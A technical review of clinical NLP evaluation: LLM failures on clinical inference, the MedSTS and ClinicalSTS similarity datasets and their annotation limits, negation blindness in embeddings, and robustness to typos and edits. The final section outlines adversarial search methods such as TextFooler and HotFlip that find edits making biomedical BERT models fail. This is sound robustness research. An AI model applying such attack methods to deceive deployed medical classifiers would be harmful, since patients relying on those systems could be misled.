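A wrong answer on NLI4CT doesn't show whether the model lacked a medical fact or failed to use it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas tried to distinguish these two causes in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They wrote ten items for each of four inference tasks, this time with all three labels. For each item, they also wrote one true and one false statement about the knowledge it required, and asked the models to judge whether each statement was true.

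| Task | Example premise | Example statement | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of using a cream; no comparison group | The cream speeds up healing | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Compositional grounding | A patient with severe kidney disease takes a full dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | The treatment should control blood sugar and protect the kidneys | 0.05 | 0.96 |
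| Epistemic verification | Symptoms and a urine culture indicate an infection, but the doctor suspects a pulled muscle | The patient has a urinary tract infection | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Risk state abstraction | 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks | The greatest risk was injection-site pain | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The accuracies are averages over six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study reports overall averages of 0.25 for inference and 0.918 for knowledge, although the inference scores it lists average about 0.21. Each model answered each item ten times, and on average 87% of its answers agreed. This figure measures agreement across repeated runs of the same text, which is different from consistency as NLI4CT defines it.

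Guessing among three labels would score 0.33, so the models did worse than chance, and they tended to repeat the same wrong answers. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas attribute this to crude rules of thumb, such as giving the doctor more weight than the test results or treating the most frequent side effect as the most dangerous. They argue that the models contain the facts but lack the structured internal representations needed to combine them, and that making models larger and training them on more data will not be enough to fix this.

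Scores this far below chance can also mean that the models apply the labels differently from the answer key. The study defines a contradiction as a statement that cannot be true if the premise is. A trial without a comparison group can't show that the cream sped up healing, but the cream may well have done so, so by that definition the answer is neutral. The study's text gives neutral as the correct answer for this item, but the task template gives contradiction. If the scoring followed the template, models that chose neutral, the better answer, were marked wrong.

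The metformin item has a similar problem. The drug is dangerous for this patient, but it could still lower their blood sugar. One model answered "neutral" because metformin isn't known to protect the kidneys, and the study counts this as a failure.

The instructions also differed. In the inference tasks, the models had to determine the "relationship" between two texts without being given definitions of the labels. In the knowledge checks, they were told to use "established medical knowledge". The true statements in those checks also included the reasoning, for example that the metformin dose is unsafe because of the patient's kidney disease. Recognising a sound argument is easier than producing one, and guessing would be right half the time. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.918 therefore comes from the design of the test. The infection item looks like a real failure, though, because in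 some answers the models acknowledged the strong evidence for an infection but still agreed with the doctor.

### Better instructions and newer models

The same research group soon showed that the low scores were not fixed. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, doubled the number of items and retested four of the six models. Their system first has the model identify which of the four tasks an item belongs to, then gives it a procedure for that task. Further prompts check and correct the answer. These are the accuracies for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

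| Task | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Task-specific procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 67.7% | 98.0% |
| Compositional grounding | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| Epistemic verification | 24.5% | 79.7% |
| Risk state abstraction | 30.5% | 81.2% |

When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 which task each item belonged to, it reached 90% on compositional grounding, up from 26.3% with the ordinary prompt. They conclude that "expressive capacity" does not limit the models. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of a fundamental limitation, because only the instructions had changed.

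The improvement doesn't show that the models learned to reason better, either. The procedure for causal claims specifies that an unsupported claim counts as a contradiction, a convention the original prompt left out. On epistemic verification, models given the procedure for the wrong task still scored 68% to 75%, compared with 21% to 32% under the ordinary prompts. Much of the benefit may have come from clearer instructions in general.

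The original study could not test the effect of model size well because its six models also differ in training. The smallest, LLaMA 3.2 with three billion parameters, had the best score on risk, but at 0.27 it was below chance. A small model that answers more randomly will score higher than a larger one that keeps giving an answer marked wrong.

A fair test would rerun the items on newer models with the labels defined, but no such results seem to have been published. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Outside medicine, *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5, without being shown solved examples, was 99% to 100% accurate at reasoning from rules at every depth tested, up to ten. This counts against the general claim that language models cannot combine facts over several steps, but it is weaker evidence about clinical cases, where the relevant rules are usually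 unstated.

In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), experts checked answers to clinical tasks against 123 criteria for reasoning. The Gemini model's answers met 28.5% of the criteria, the GPT model's 30.9% and the Claude model's 42.3%. These percentages depend on how demanding the experts made the criteria, so they cannot be compared with the 2025 accuracies.

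*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the inference task. It tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. Each system had to find the evidence itself, then answer yes or no, or say that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when correct answers reached through prohibited shortcuts didn't count.

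These scores are far above the 2025 averages on what looks like a harder task, though the questions, tools and answer options all differ. They make it hard to argue that language models can't combine clinical facts. But all 16 systems too often gave a definite answer when the record could not settle the question. A model with this habit would also tend to choose entailment or contradiction when the right label was neutral. NLI4CT has only those two labels, so it cannot detect this error.

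## Semantic similarity: scoring how close two clinical sentences are

Unlike a textual inference answer, which is either right or wrong, a similarity rating can be nearly right, and two careful experts can differ by a point. The main clinical datasets are MedSTS, from 2018, and an enlarged version called ClinicalSTS, which 33 teams used in a 2019 competition. n2c2 (the successor to i2b2) and the Open Health Natural Language Processing (OHNLP) consortium organised the competition. All the sentences come from notes at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

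### Pairs that already look alike

Wang and colleagues started from 3 million notes on primary-care patients. They kept only sentences that occurred in several patients' records, since these are unlikely to identify anyone. They then compared the sentences by three measures of surface similarity, each running from 0 to 1: matching stretches of characters, shared words and Levenshtein distance. The 174,629 pairs that averaged at least 0.45 became MedSTS, and two clinical experts rated 1,068 of them.

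Both filters limit what the dataset can test. A sentence that recurs in several records is probably a template or stock phrase, not a doctor's description of an unusual case. The 0.45 cut-off also removes most pairs that say the same thing in different words, such as "He is febrile" and "The patient is running a temperature". A good score therefore shows that a system can grade pairs that look alike, but it is weak evidence that the system would recognise a paraphrase with no words in common.

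For the 2019 competition, the organisers repeated the procedure on notes from GE and Epic record systems, and experts rated 1,006 more pairs. *The 2019 n2c2/OHNLP Track on Clinical Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reports a final dataset of 1,642 training pairs and 412 test pairs. Nearly two-thirds of the training pairs came from MedSTS, but all the test pairs were new.

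### What the experts scored high and low

The pairs below show how the experts applied the 0–5 scale. They come from the organisers' overview and from two teams' papers, *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes* (Mahajan, Poddar and colleagues, 2020) and *Benchmarking Effectiveness and Efficiency of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Textual Similarity* (Chen, Rankine and colleagues, 2021). Some pairs are shortened or reworded.

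| Score | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | He denies chest pain or shortness of breath | He denies shortness of breath or chest pain |
| 4 | All questions were answered to the parent's satisfaction | All questions were answered and consent was given to proceed |
| 3 | Minocycline (an antibiotic), one capsule daily | Oxycodone (an opioid painkiller), every 4 hours as needed |
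| 1.5 | Positive for gait problem, joint swelling and extremity pain | Negative for back pain, myalgias and extremity pain |
| 1 | Oxycodone, every 4 hours as needed | Pantoprazole (an antacid), twice daily before meals |
| 0 | The patient agreed to talk to a social worker | The patient could explain the discussion in their own words |

The scores for the two drug pairs are hard to reconcile because they differ by two points, though oxycodone is no more like an antibiotic than like an antacid. One annotator explained that oxycodone appears with antibiotics more often in the records, but that reflects prescribing rather than what the sentences mean. Two of the annotators were nurses, and the annotators suggested bringing in pharmacists for such pairs.

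The scores also don't always follow medical importance. Two otherwise identical thank-you messages got a 4 because one named a nurse and the other a doctor. But the MedSTS guidelines' example of a 5 is a pair of inhaler prescriptions, one for 2 puffs and one for 1–2 puffs, even though the difference in dose would probably matter more to a doctor.

### How much agreement allows

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that treats scores of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 5. It was 0.67 for the 2018 data, which Wang and colleagues called high, and 0.6 for the new pairs in 2019, which the organisers called moderate. The 2018 annotators had trouble scoring consistently, and the researchers concluded that the guidelines needed more definitions and examples.

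The correct answer for each pair is the average of two ratings, so it contains some of each expert's error. If the errors are independent and equally large, and the two experts' ratings have a correlation of ρ, then even a system that knew the true similarity of every pair could expect a correlation with their average of only

√(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

This is 0.90 when ρ = 0.67 and 0.87 when ρ = 0.6. The winning system in 2019 scored 0.90, slightly above the 0.87.

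This is possible. Kappa can be well below the correlation for the same ratings, depending on the weights, so the real ceiling may be higher. The experts' errors may also not be independent. If both tend to score oxycodone close to antibiotics, a model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same, which will raise its correlation without making it better at judging similarity. At this level, a gain of a point or two may only mean that a system has become better at predicting these particular annotators' scores. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that the models had overfitted to the dataset.

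### Two ways to produce a rating

A model can read both sentences together, as the fine-tuned BERT in BLUE does. Every word can then affect how the model represents every other word, so the model can detect that one sentence contains a "no" and the other doesn't. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2021) fine-tuned BERT models in *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models*. In these models, a final layer turns the representation of a marker at the start of the sequence into a rating. Prompted language models also read both sentences together, but Wu and colleagues ask them for a whole number, so their answers can never match an average rating of 3.5.

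The alternative is to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding, without looking at the other sentence. A program then compares the two vectors, usually by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ uₖvₖ / (√Σuₖ² × √Σvₖ²)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems replace the cosine with a small network trained on experts' ratings. Chen and colleagues did this with BioSentVec, an embedding model for biomedical text.

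Encoding each sentence as a separate vector is much faster than reading the two sentences together. On a single CPU, BioSentVec, which uses separate vectors, took 1.5 seconds to process the test set, while BioBERT, which reads the sentences together, took 85. Their average correlations were almost the same, at 0.850 and 0.848. The speed difference matters most for removing duplicates, because a record with 1,000 sentences contains 499,500 pairs. At that speed, BioBERT would take more than a day to score them all, whereas an embedding model has to process each sentence only once. GPUs would shorten both times.

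### The 2019 results

IBM's team won with a correlation of 0.9010, and Chen and colleagues' team came second with 0.8967, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median of the 87 submissions was 0.83. Mahajan and colleagues, of the IBM team, trained ClinicalBERT on related datasets before fine-tuning it for this task, and they chose the datasets for each round by studying the previous round's errors. They then combined it with other models and hand-made features for medications. These systems are now dated, but the dataset's properties still affect the results of any model tested on it.

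One of those properties is how the scores are distributed. In the test set, 65% of the pairs score below 2 and 20% score 4 or more, with few in between, so a system can do well without fine judgement. If it gave one low rating to every pair that the experts scored below 3 and one high rating to the rest, its correlation with the experts' scores would be about 0.9, level with the winner's, by a rough calculation from the published distribution.

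The baseline also differed between datasets. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.68 on MedSTS but 0.28 on the 2019 test set, where the best surface measure, which counts shared words, had 0.37. A given correlation is therefore more impressive on the 2019 test set than on MedSTS. Within the 2019 test set, the median system scored 0.84 on pairs from Epic and 0.78 on pairs from GE, although GE supplied most of the training data. The best system on the Epic pairs was not among the top five on the GE pairs.

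### Errors behind similar correlations

Chen and colleagues trained five models ten times each. The average correlations were all between 0.82 and 0.85, but the models made different errors. On pairs that the experts scored from 4 to 5, ClinicalBERT had a mean squared error of over 2.5, or a typical error of about 1.6 points, while BioSentVec's was below 1. These pairs are a fifth of the test set, but at that rate would account for more than half of ClinicalBERT's total squared error.

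Some of the errors are surprising. ClinicalBERT gave 2.3 and BioSentVec gave 3.9 to the sentences that list chest pain and shortness of breath in opposite orders, when the correct score was 5. ClinicalBERT also gave 2.5 to two normal heart examinations, one "without murmurs, gallops, or rubs" and the other with "no abnormal heart sounds or murmur", which the experts had scored 5. A program that used these scores to remove duplicates would leave both sentences in each pair in the record.

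Ormerod and colleagues read the 100 worst predictions of their own system, which came sixth, and found mostly the opposite error. The rating was too high in 77 of them, often because the sentences were prescriptions for different drugs or shared a template. Both results fit a system whose ratings fall too close to the middle of the scale.

The training data may explain part of this. *Adapting Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)* (Kades, Sellner and colleagues, 2021) reports an average score of 2.79 in the training set and 1.76 in the test set. Prescription pairs made up 9% of the training set but 23% of the test set, where their average score was 1.10. A model that had learned the training set's averages would rate many test pairs too high.

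Kades and colleagues tried to improve predictions for the prescription pairs with a graph of drugs. If the experts had compared drug A with drug B and drug B with drug C, the graph gave an estimate for A and C. On the test set, this lowered the average prediction for prescriptions from 2.58 to 1.78 and raised the overall correlation from 0.849 to 0.862. But the method tended to lower ratings in general, which happened to suit this test set. Kades and colleagues warn that it is easy to get "deceptive results" when the training and test sets differ this much.

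### What Pearson correlation misses

Suppose the experts score five pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows three systems' ratings of the same pairs.

| Ratings | What is wrong | Pearson correlation | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Every rating is one point too low | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | The system hardly distinguishes the pairs | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | Only the equivalent pair is wrong | 0.83 | 0.40 |

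The system with the smallest average error has the lowest correlation. Pearson correlation ignores a constant shift and a uniform pull towards the middle, because a straight line can correct both. That is reasonable if a program only ranks sentences, for example to list the closest matches to a query. It is a problem if the program deletes every sentence rated above 4.5. With the first two sets of ratings, it would never delete anything, and if every rating were a point too high, it would delete sentences that differ in their details.

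Real systems make such errors too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ClinicalBERT's ratings had an average correlation of 0.844 with the experts' scores. Squaring this gives 0.71, the share of the variation in those scores that the ratings could explain after the best straight-line correction. Without the correction, the share was 0.64.

A single correlation can also hide a change in performance on one kind of sentence. On the training data, Kades and colleagues' graph cut the mean squared error on prescription pairs from 0.70 to 0.58, but the overall correlation rose only from 0.860 to 0.862. Reporting the error for each type of sentence and each part of the scale would reveal such changes and make it easier to interpret the large losses that Moradi and colleagues measured on this task under noise.

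### "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour"

Negation is the most worrying case for methods that compare separate vectors. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested language models that extract data from pathology and radiology reports. They compared three embedding models on short example pairs to choose one for grading the free-text answers.

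| Pair | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

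These cosines don't correspond to points on the 0–5 scale. The medical model gives 0.77 even to two unrelated parts of the body, so its 0.96 is less extreme than it looks. The ranking is a more serious problem, because all three models score the opposite tumour findings as more similar than two names for a heart attack. Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model because it handled abbreviations and translations best. They advise against relying on it for negated or uncertain findings, and recommend fixed categories with explicit rules instead.

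An invented example with vectors of three numbers shows how this can happen. The first two numbers stand for topic and wording, and the third is positive if the finding is present and negative if it is absent. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence | Cosine after doubling the third number |
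|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tumour | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| No evidence of tumour | (3, 0, −1) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| The scan shows a tumour | (2, 2, 1) | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The vectors record the negation, but the cosine adds up all the numbers, and the shared topic adds 9 to the sum while the opposite findings subtract only 1. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved the text vectors in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity comparison did not use this information. The form "no X", which is common in clinical notes, gave the weakest signal of the four forms of negation that the study compared.

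Newer models still have this problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a copy that added the words "very well". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

### Giving negation more weight

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured the problem on pairs of general English sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and ten embedding models compared the original with both its negation and its partner. When people had rated the partner 4 or more out of 5, the eight newer models still placed the negation closer than the partner in 23% of cases on average. For partners rated between 3 and 4, the negation was closer about half the time.

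Cao's correction works like the doubling in the invented example. It uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. For each number in the embedding, it calculates how much that number adds to the original's similarity with the paraphrase, minus what it adds to the similarity with the negation. Averaging over the training examples gives a value v̄ₖ for the k-th number, whose weight is then

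wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

The sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding, and a larger value of a gives more weight to the numbers that separate paraphrases from negations. The embedding model stays the same, so users can switch the weights off for tasks where only the topic matters.

With the weights, the newer models picked the paraphrase over the negation in 82% of cases instead of 77%. On a harder test that combined negations with antonyms and offered three candidates, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 74% after only 200 training examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best model that Cao tested, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, improved from 82% to 87%.

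The correction also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point, from 86.6 to 85.7 (multiplied by 100). Cao argues that the definitions of the 0–5 scores are based mainly on topic and leave out negation. If so, a model that pays more attention to negation would agree less with the ratings. This explanation is plausible, but the weights also reduce the influence of other useful information, which could lower the correlation by itself.

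Another approach is to retrain the embedding model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training on sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other, so that the model learns to represent them differently. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that retraining the text half of an image-and-text model made it more sensitive to negation, though the data covered one condition at one institution. It is still unclear whether either method works across clinical notes. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) calls the testing of medical embedding models fragmented and narrow, and counts only 12 medical datasets in MTEB, the standard collection of embedding tests.

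### Similarity is not equivalence

Arguably, the models are doing what the task asks, which is to rate similarity rather than equivalence. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" have a lot in common, and someone searching a record for everything about a tumour would want both sentences. Whether a high rating is an error depends on the annotation guidelines, and the MedSTS definitions don't mention negation. An expert could rate these opposite findings 3, because important information differs, or 1, because they share only a topic.

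The experts scored the "Positive for" and "Negative for" pair 1.5, which suggests that they did take opposite findings seriously. But the two sentences also list mostly different symptoms, so it is impossible to tell how much of the low score is due to the negation. Having the same experts score a few hundred pairs that differ only in a negation would settle how they treat it.

This reply explains a moderately high rating better than it explains the order of the ratings. All three of Spaanderman and colleagues' models rated the tumour pair, which reports opposite findings, above two names for the same disease, and no reading of the 0–5 definitions supports that order. If the ratings are used to remove duplicates, as Wang and colleagues intended, even a rare mistake of this kind could delete the sentence that says a tumour is gone.

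Such mistakes would barely lower the usual score, correlation. A system could match the experts exactly on 402 of the 412 test pairs and rate the other ten, which have opposite findings, 4.5 instead of 1.5. Given the spread of scores in the test set, its correlation would still be about 0.96, well above the winner's.

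## The same errors introduced into all four tasks

Ten badly rated pairs may hardly change a correlation, but small errors throughout a test set do change it. When Moradi and colleagues made one change to each test item, such as adding a typing error or removing a word, scores fell on all four tasks, and semantic similarity lost the most. Their 2021 study still seems to be the only one that introduces the same errors into all four tasks. Its models are now obsolete, so the exact losses are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between tasks is more useful, though it depends heavily on the type of edit.

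### Three models and sixteen kinds of edit

Moradi and colleagues fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo for each task. All three models' pretraining data included hospital notes from MIMIC-III. ClinicalELMo has the oldest design and builds its representation of each word from letters, while the other two split words into longer pieces. The datasets were EBM PICO for entities, i2b2 2010 for relations, MedNLI for inference and the 2019 ClinicalSTS data for similarity.

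A program made seven kinds of edit to letters and nine to words:

| Edit | Example | Labels checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | seizure → sezure | No |
| Insert a letter | patient → pataient | No |
| Repeat a letter | abdominal → abdomminal | No |
| Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | metastasis → metastasos | No |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | found → fuond | No |
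| Use a common misspelling | pacemaker → pacemkaer | No |
| Change capitals | nasal → NASAL | No |
| Abbreviate a phrase | shortness of breath → SOB | No |
| Spell out an abbreviation | GI → gastrointestinal | No |
| Repeat a word | seizure activity → seizure seizure activity | No |
| Make the verb disagree with its subject | has been → have been | No |
| Change the verb's tense | revealed → reveals | No |
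| Delete a word | acutely short of breath → short of breath | Yes |
| Add or remove a negation | developed → did not develop | Yes |
| Change the word order | listed in the Treatment Plan → in the Plan Treatment listed | Yes |
| Use a "synonym" | procedure → therapy | Yes |

The last four edits can change the correct answer or make the text meaningless, so the researchers checked these items by hand, corrected labels that no longer fitted and removed text that no longer made sense. They stopped when they had 200 items for each of the four edits on each dataset, or 3,200 in all. They don't explain how they chose a new rating when an edit changed how similar two sentences were. The "synonyms" came from a program that finds words used in similar contexts, so many are only related in meaning, like "therapy" for "procedure".

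The other twelve edits went into the full test sets without a check.

### One to four changes per item

The next table gives the average loss over the three models, in points. The program made only one kind of change to each item, up to a limit of either one or four changes.

| Task | Average clean score | One letter-level change | Four letter-level changes | One word-level change | Four word-level changes |
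|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 82.3 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Entities | 73.6 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Inference | 82.0 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Relations | 72.2 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

The tasks rank in the same order in all four columns of losses, but the gap narrows as letter-level errors accumulate. With one such error, similarity lost 1.7 times as many points as relation extraction, and with four it lost only 1.2 times as many. With word-level changes, the ratio also shrinks, from 1.5 to 1.3, although the gap in points grows slightly.

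The first error lowers performance the most. In the similarity task, one letter-level change lowered the score by 7.7 points, and the next three together lowered it by only 4.5 more. A system that loses eight points to a single typing error therefore won't necessarily fail on a carelessly typed note.

These losses also come from tests in which nearly every item contains an error, which is rarely true of real text. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14% of health-related searches contain typing errors. If 14% of the sentence pairs in a similarity task contained errors, the average loss would be about one point instead of 7.7. The rate in hospital notes may be quite different, and even when the average loss is small, a single wrong answer about a dangerous drug could harm a patient.

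ClinicalELMo was the least sensitive to letter-level errors, losing an average of 5.0 points over the four tasks, compared with 6.3 for ClinicalBERT and 6.9 for ClinicalXLNet. Moradi and colleagues suggest that ClinicalELMo's letter-based design helped. But it started with the lowest scores and still had the lowest score on every task after the errors were introduced, while ClinicalXLNet lost the most and still scored highest. Choosing among these models by robustness alone would therefore mean choosing the one that performed worst on noisy text.

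The researchers fine-tuned every model three more times to check whether the results were due to chance in a single training run, and found no significant difference between the runs. That comparison pooled the results, so it doesn't test whether the order of the four tasks would be the same on other data.

### The order changes with the edit

The averages combine edits that have quite different effects. Here are the losses for seven of the sixteen, again averaged over the three models with at most one change per item:

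| Edit | Entities | Relations | Inference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misspelling | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Phrase abbreviated | 7.2 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Abbreviation spelled out | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Verb disagrees with subject | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Word repeated | 7.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Word order changed | 13.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Negation added or removed | 8.3 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

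Each of the four tasks had the largest loss for at least one type of error. Relation extraction was the least affected on average, but it lost more than the other tasks when the verb disagreed with its subject, even though "the patient have been given" is clear to a reader.

Of the seven letter-level edits, common misspellings did the most harm on every task. They came from a list of mistakes people make on Wikipedia, so they are probably the most realistic of the seven. Random typing errors, which are easier to generate, may make the models look somewhat better than they are. Abbreviations are also realistic, since doctors use them constantly, and on all four tasks performance fell more when the program abbreviated a phrase than when it spelled one out.

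Changing the word order lowered entity recognition scores by 13 points, by far the task's largest loss in the table. The edit can break up a span, and it can change much more of the text than a typing error does. The program shuffled a randomly chosen run of words, anywhere from two words to all but one, so "one change" could scramble nearly the whole text. Moradi and colleagues conclude that ClinicalXLNet handles changed word order better than the other models, possibly because its pretraining involved predicting words in many different orders. This is true on three tasks, including relation extraction, where it lost only 2.1 points, but on entity recognition it lost 14.1, more than either of the other models.

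The negation row measures something different from the other rows, because the edit often changes the correct answer. On MedNLI, ClinicalBERT's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 70.0%, ClinicalXLNet's from 85.1% to 72.3% and ClinicalELMo's from 78.5% to 63.3%. Even these lower scores may overstate how well the models handle negation, since some correct answers could come from a tendency to label any negative hypothesis a contradiction. In entity recognition, a negated sentence should normally contain the same entities as before, yet F1 fell by 8.3 points.

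Including negation in the word-level average also affects the study's conclusion that models are more sensitive to word-level noise than to letter-level noise. Without negation, the average word-level loss on inference falls from 6.6 to 5.8 points, about the same as the letter-level loss.

The hand-checked rows are less precise than the others. They compare scores on 200 edited items with clean scores on the full test set. An accuracy of about 70% on 200 items has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the one-point difference between inference and similarity under negation is too small to interpret. The difference between those two tasks and the other two is more believable.

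A companion study found both patterns in general English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo with nearly the same edits, using news stories for the entity task and captions, headlines and forum posts for the similarity task. On average, changing word order lowered scores by 21 points on entities and 9 on similarity, while negation lowered them by 7 points on entities and 15 on similarity.

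For ordinary typing errors, the order of the two tasks was reversed on general text. Over the seven letter-level edits, the average loss was 11.8 points for entity recognition and 10.0 for semantic similarity, whereas on clinical text similarity lost more. The greater loss on clinical similarity therefore can't be a fixed property of the two tasks and must depend partly on the datasets.

### Two errors by ClinicalBERT

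Moradi and colleagues print six items that ClinicalBERT got right before the edit and wrong afterwards. One is from the relation task:

> Electroencphalogram revealed the patient was experiencing persistent sezure activity.

In one relation extraction example, a letter is missing from "electroencephalogram", a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and another from "seizure". The correct relation is that the test revealed the problem. ClinicalBERT classified the test as one done to investigate the problem, even though the word "revealed" was unchanged.

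Both errors are inside the marked terms, which placeholders such as TEST and PROBLEM would have replaced. ClinicalBERT's input in this experiment must therefore have included the terms themselves, so placeholders can't explain why performance on relation extraction fell relatively little.

In another example, from the similarity task, experts had given a rating of 4.5 to the sentences "He denies any shortness of breath or difficulty breathing" and "Patient denies any chest pain or shortness of breath". After the program changed "shortness of breath" to "SOB" in both and "chest pain" to "CP", ClinicalBERT's rating fell to 3.

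Any doctor would understand both abbreviations, and both sentences use the same one for the shared symptom. But the edit leaves the sentences with less text in common, because a three-letter abbreviation replaces the three-word phrase they shared. A rating that depended heavily on overlapping words would therefore fall. The error is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that ClinicalBERT works this way.

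### Whether medical readers still understood the text

A model's failure on text that a doctor can't understand either is weak evidence that the model is unreliable. Moradi and colleagues therefore gave 50 edited items to ten people who had a medical degree or were studying for one. These readers judged whether each item was still understandable and still meant the same as the original, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

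| Majority verdict | Twelve supposedly harmless edits (30 items) | Deletion, negation, word order and "synonyms" (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable, same meaning | 87% | 30% |
| Understandable, different meaning | 3% | 25% |
| Not understandable | 0% | 40% |
| Tie | 10% | 5% |

The result justifies checking the second group by hand. It also shows the risk of deleting or shuffling words automatically and then attributing the whole drop in score to a failure of the model.

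In the first group, 26 of the 30 items (87%) kept their meaning, one changed meaning and three were ties, which is reassuring but leaves some doubt. The items cover twelve kinds of edit, so there are only two or three examples of each, too few to tell whether any one kind regularly changes the meaning. Agreement between the readers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.51. If one item in 30 no longer fits its label, that alone could account for up to 3.3 of the 5.9 points of accuracy lost on average on MedNLI after a letter-level change. Most of the loss probably reflects real mistakes by the models, since people can usually still read a word with a swapped letter.

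The readers also judged the meaning in general, not whether the correct answer to a particular task stayed the same.

### Edits chosen to make a model fail

In the experiments so far, a program chose words more or less at random. To find adversarial edits, Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, used four search methods against four biomedical versions of BERT and its relative RoBERTa. One method, TextFooler, replaces words in roughly these steps:

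1. Remove each word in turn and measure how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out common ones such as "the".
2. For a word near the top of the ranking, find the words with the closest meanings according to word vectors trained on biomedical articles. Keep only those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence, and discard the result if a similarity model rates it too far from the original.
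4. Keep an edited sentence if the model now gives a wrong answer.

TextFooler needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. HotFlip uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which change would most harm its performance. DeepWordBug ranks words by their effect on the answer and then misspells the highest-ranked ones. TextBugger works with or without access to the model's internals.

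The study covers relations, inference and similarity, but not entities. The table gives the average loss over the four models:

| Search method | What it changes | Relations | Inference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Letters | 22.1 | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 20.7 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| TextBugger without access to the model | Letters | 23.0 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| TextBugger with access to the model | Letters | 18.3 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
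| Average of the four | Letters | 21.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| TextFooler | Words | 14.3 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Average of all word-level methods | Words | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 |

Relation extraction scores fell the least under ordinary noise, but in this study they fell the most on average when letters were changed. However, the two studies share only one dataset, MedNLI. The study here tests relation extraction on BioText, which asks how a disease and a treatment are related in text from research abstracts, and similarity on the older MedSTS.

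The order also depends on the search method. TextFooler produced the same order as ordinary noise, with similarity losing the most and relation extraction the least. Over all the word-level methods, the three tasks are practically tied. Comparisons with the similarity task are unreliable because Moradi and Samwald define a successful attack as one that changes the model's label, and a similarity rating has no label. They don't say how far a rating had to move for an attack to count as successful.

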